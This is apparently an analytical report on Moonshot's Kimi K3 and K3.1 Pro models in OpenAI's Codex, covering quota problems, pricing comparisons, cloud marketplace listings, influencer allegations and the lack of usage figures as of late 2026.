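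Moonshot's own subscribers noticed the token use within hours. 孙欣 reported that when one subscriber asked the model to review a project's structure, it started five subagents and used up a five-hour allowance in little more than ten minutes. On 26 October Moonshot apologised for rate limits and "unnecessary" use of quota. It gave subscribers back a quarter of their monthly allowance and said it was reducing needless subagent calls and overlong output, according to the statement reproduced in 扬子晚报's *会员使用K3.1 Pro时出现限流及不必要的额度消耗，月之暗面Kimi致歉，公布补偿方案* (2026). It was the company's third apology over capacity or quotas since April.

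Some of this waste came from the software around the model. In *技术至上的kimi，遇到了全球化难题*, 田渝 (2026) asked K3.1 Pro in Moonshot's desktop app for a short video of a pelican on a bicycle. Plugins used almost 98% of the quota the task consumed, and the model used the rest. In Codex, OpenAI's harness would manage the tools and subagents, so the app's bills are a poor guide to what a Codex user would pay. The results from Artificial Analysis are a better guide, but they do not come from Codex either.

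### Using K3.1 Pro in Codex

Neither Baseten nor OpenAI is known to have offered K3.1 Pro through the OpenAI Marketplace. Baseten would have good reason to, since the model should run on the machines the company already uses for K3.

A developer could probably connect Codex to K3.1 Pro without Baseten. On launch day Willison sent a prompt to Moonshot's API from his own command-line program, using the `--responses` option. This suggests that Moonshot's servers, which in July used only the older Chat Completions format, now accepted the Responses format that Codex requires. If so, the developer would need only to enter Moonshot's address and a key in the Codex settings, without a translating proxy.

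That route lacks most of what made the September arrangement attractive to large companies. Moonshot bills the customer, and the spending does not count towards an OpenAI commitment. The customer's source code also goes to Moonshot's own servers, where Baseten's promises about US hosting and zero data retention do not apply.

### The influencer allegations

On 24 October an X user called Elshayib alleged that Moonshot was paying influencers outside China to promote Kimi and asking them not to label the posts as paid partnerships. According to 孙欣, Moonshot had not responded by 30 October, and no later response is known.

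The allegation makes enthusiastic posts on X weaker evidence of how good K3.1 Pro is or how many people use it. It does not affect the test scores from Artificial Analysis, which ran the model itself. It also does not apply to Philip Kiely's post about Codex, because he openly works for the company that sells the service.

Moonshot did answer another accusation that autumn, denying Anthropic's claim that it had forwarded about 300,000 requests, presumably to Claude. In July its head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin (黄震昕), had also denied that K3 owed its abilities to distillation, as 林文琪 (2026) reported for 南方都市报 in *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑*. He attributed the improvement to Moonshot's own changes to the model's architecture.

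### OpenAI's new models and cloud listings

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November. On 17 November Artificial Analysis ranked the new Astra second among all models, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. K3.1 Pro's lead over OpenAI's best model on that index had lasted less than four weeks.

For someone choosing a model in Codex, the important comparison is between K3 and GPT-6.2 Sol. If Sol costs the same as its predecessor, the example session would cost $1.46, 40% less than on K3. OpenAI would have to charge about two-thirds more for Sol than for its predecessor before K3 became cheaper per token.

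OpenAI also made it easier to buy Codex without signing a contract with OpenAI. In October, its models and Codex became available on Google Cloud's marketplace. Haranas reports that purchases there can count towards Google savings plans that cover several model developers, so customers can get a discount without committing to one developer. The arrangement was still small in late November. Colleen Kapase of OpenAI described it as a few pilots with a few customers.

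ChatGPT Enterprise, which includes Codex, followed on Amazon's marketplace on 9 November. Amazon's customers get the same models and functions as those who buy from OpenAI, and receive new features at the same time. This largely removes one reason a company might have had for signing with OpenAI directly, which was to avoid waiting for updates.

These listings mean that fewer companies will find the Baseten arrangement the easiest way to get K3. A firm that has committed to spend a large amount with Amazon can buy ChatGPT Enterprise and K3 there, and count eligible spending on both towards that commitment. Shub Bhowmick, who runs the consultancy Tredence, told Haranas that developers want to combine models and route work between them, and that the big cloud companies will make this possible. Tredence is a partner of both OpenAI and Google, so he has an interest in that outcome, but Amazon's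 catalogue already supports his point.

K3 in Codex therefore now suits only firms that have a direct OpenAI commitment and have already tested K3 on their own code, or that need an open-weight model they can later move to another host. A firm starting in December would do better to test GPT-6.2 Sol first and, if it wants open weights, K3.1 Pro.

### How much companies use Kimi K3 in Codex

There is no public figure for the use of Kimi K3 in Codex, and no customer is known by name. That does not show that nobody uses it, since companies rarely announce which models their programmers choose. The available figures measure something else:

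| Figure | What it measures | Why it does not show use in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Over $300 million in mid-June | Moonshot's recurring revenue, expressed as a yearly rate | It predates K3 and covers the whole company |
| 400% growth, announced in June | Paying Kimi users outside China | It predates K3, and Codex users are not Moonshot's customers |
| 400% growth, announced in June | Moonshot's revenue from its API | It predates K3, and Baseten runs K3 on its own service |
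| Over a billion model calls a day in June | All the models that Baseten runs | It predates K3 and includes every kind of customer |

The first three come from 林文琪, who does not give the period over which users and API revenue grew. They show that Moonshot's foreign business was growing quickly before K3 existed, but cannot show whether the Codex arrangement added to it.

Usage rankings from public routing services would not fill the gap. OpenRouter, for example, can count only requests that pass through it, and a Codex request charged to an OpenAI commitment goes to Baseten either directly or through OpenAI.

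Better figures may come from Moonshot's planned share sale. 孙欣 cites foreign reports that the company had filed confidentially in Hong Kong and could list as early as the first quarter of 2027, after a funding round that valued it at about $50 billion. A prospectus would normally break down revenue and describe important contracts, perhaps including those with American hosts. It probably wouldn't mention Codex separately unless the sums were large.

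### Whether the offer still stood in December

In early December 2026, customers could probably still charge their use of Kimi K3 to an OpenAI spending commitment, but the latest evidence is about a month old. At the end of October, 孙欣 still listed Codex's enterprise billing as one way to get K3. Baseten was still running K3 on its shared service on 5 November, when it reported errors with the model.

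K3 may not stay on Baseten for long. Baseten retired K2.6 and K2.7 ten weeks after K3 came out, and ten weeks after the launch of K3.1 Pro would be around New Year. Baseten might keep K3 longer for customers who have built on it, or if it does not add K3.1 Pro.

EconoTimes reported on 28 November that US limits on advanced computing could stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. A customer that chose K3 hoping for steady upgrades would then have to wait longer for them. OpenAI, by comparison, had replaced its mid-range model three times since early September.
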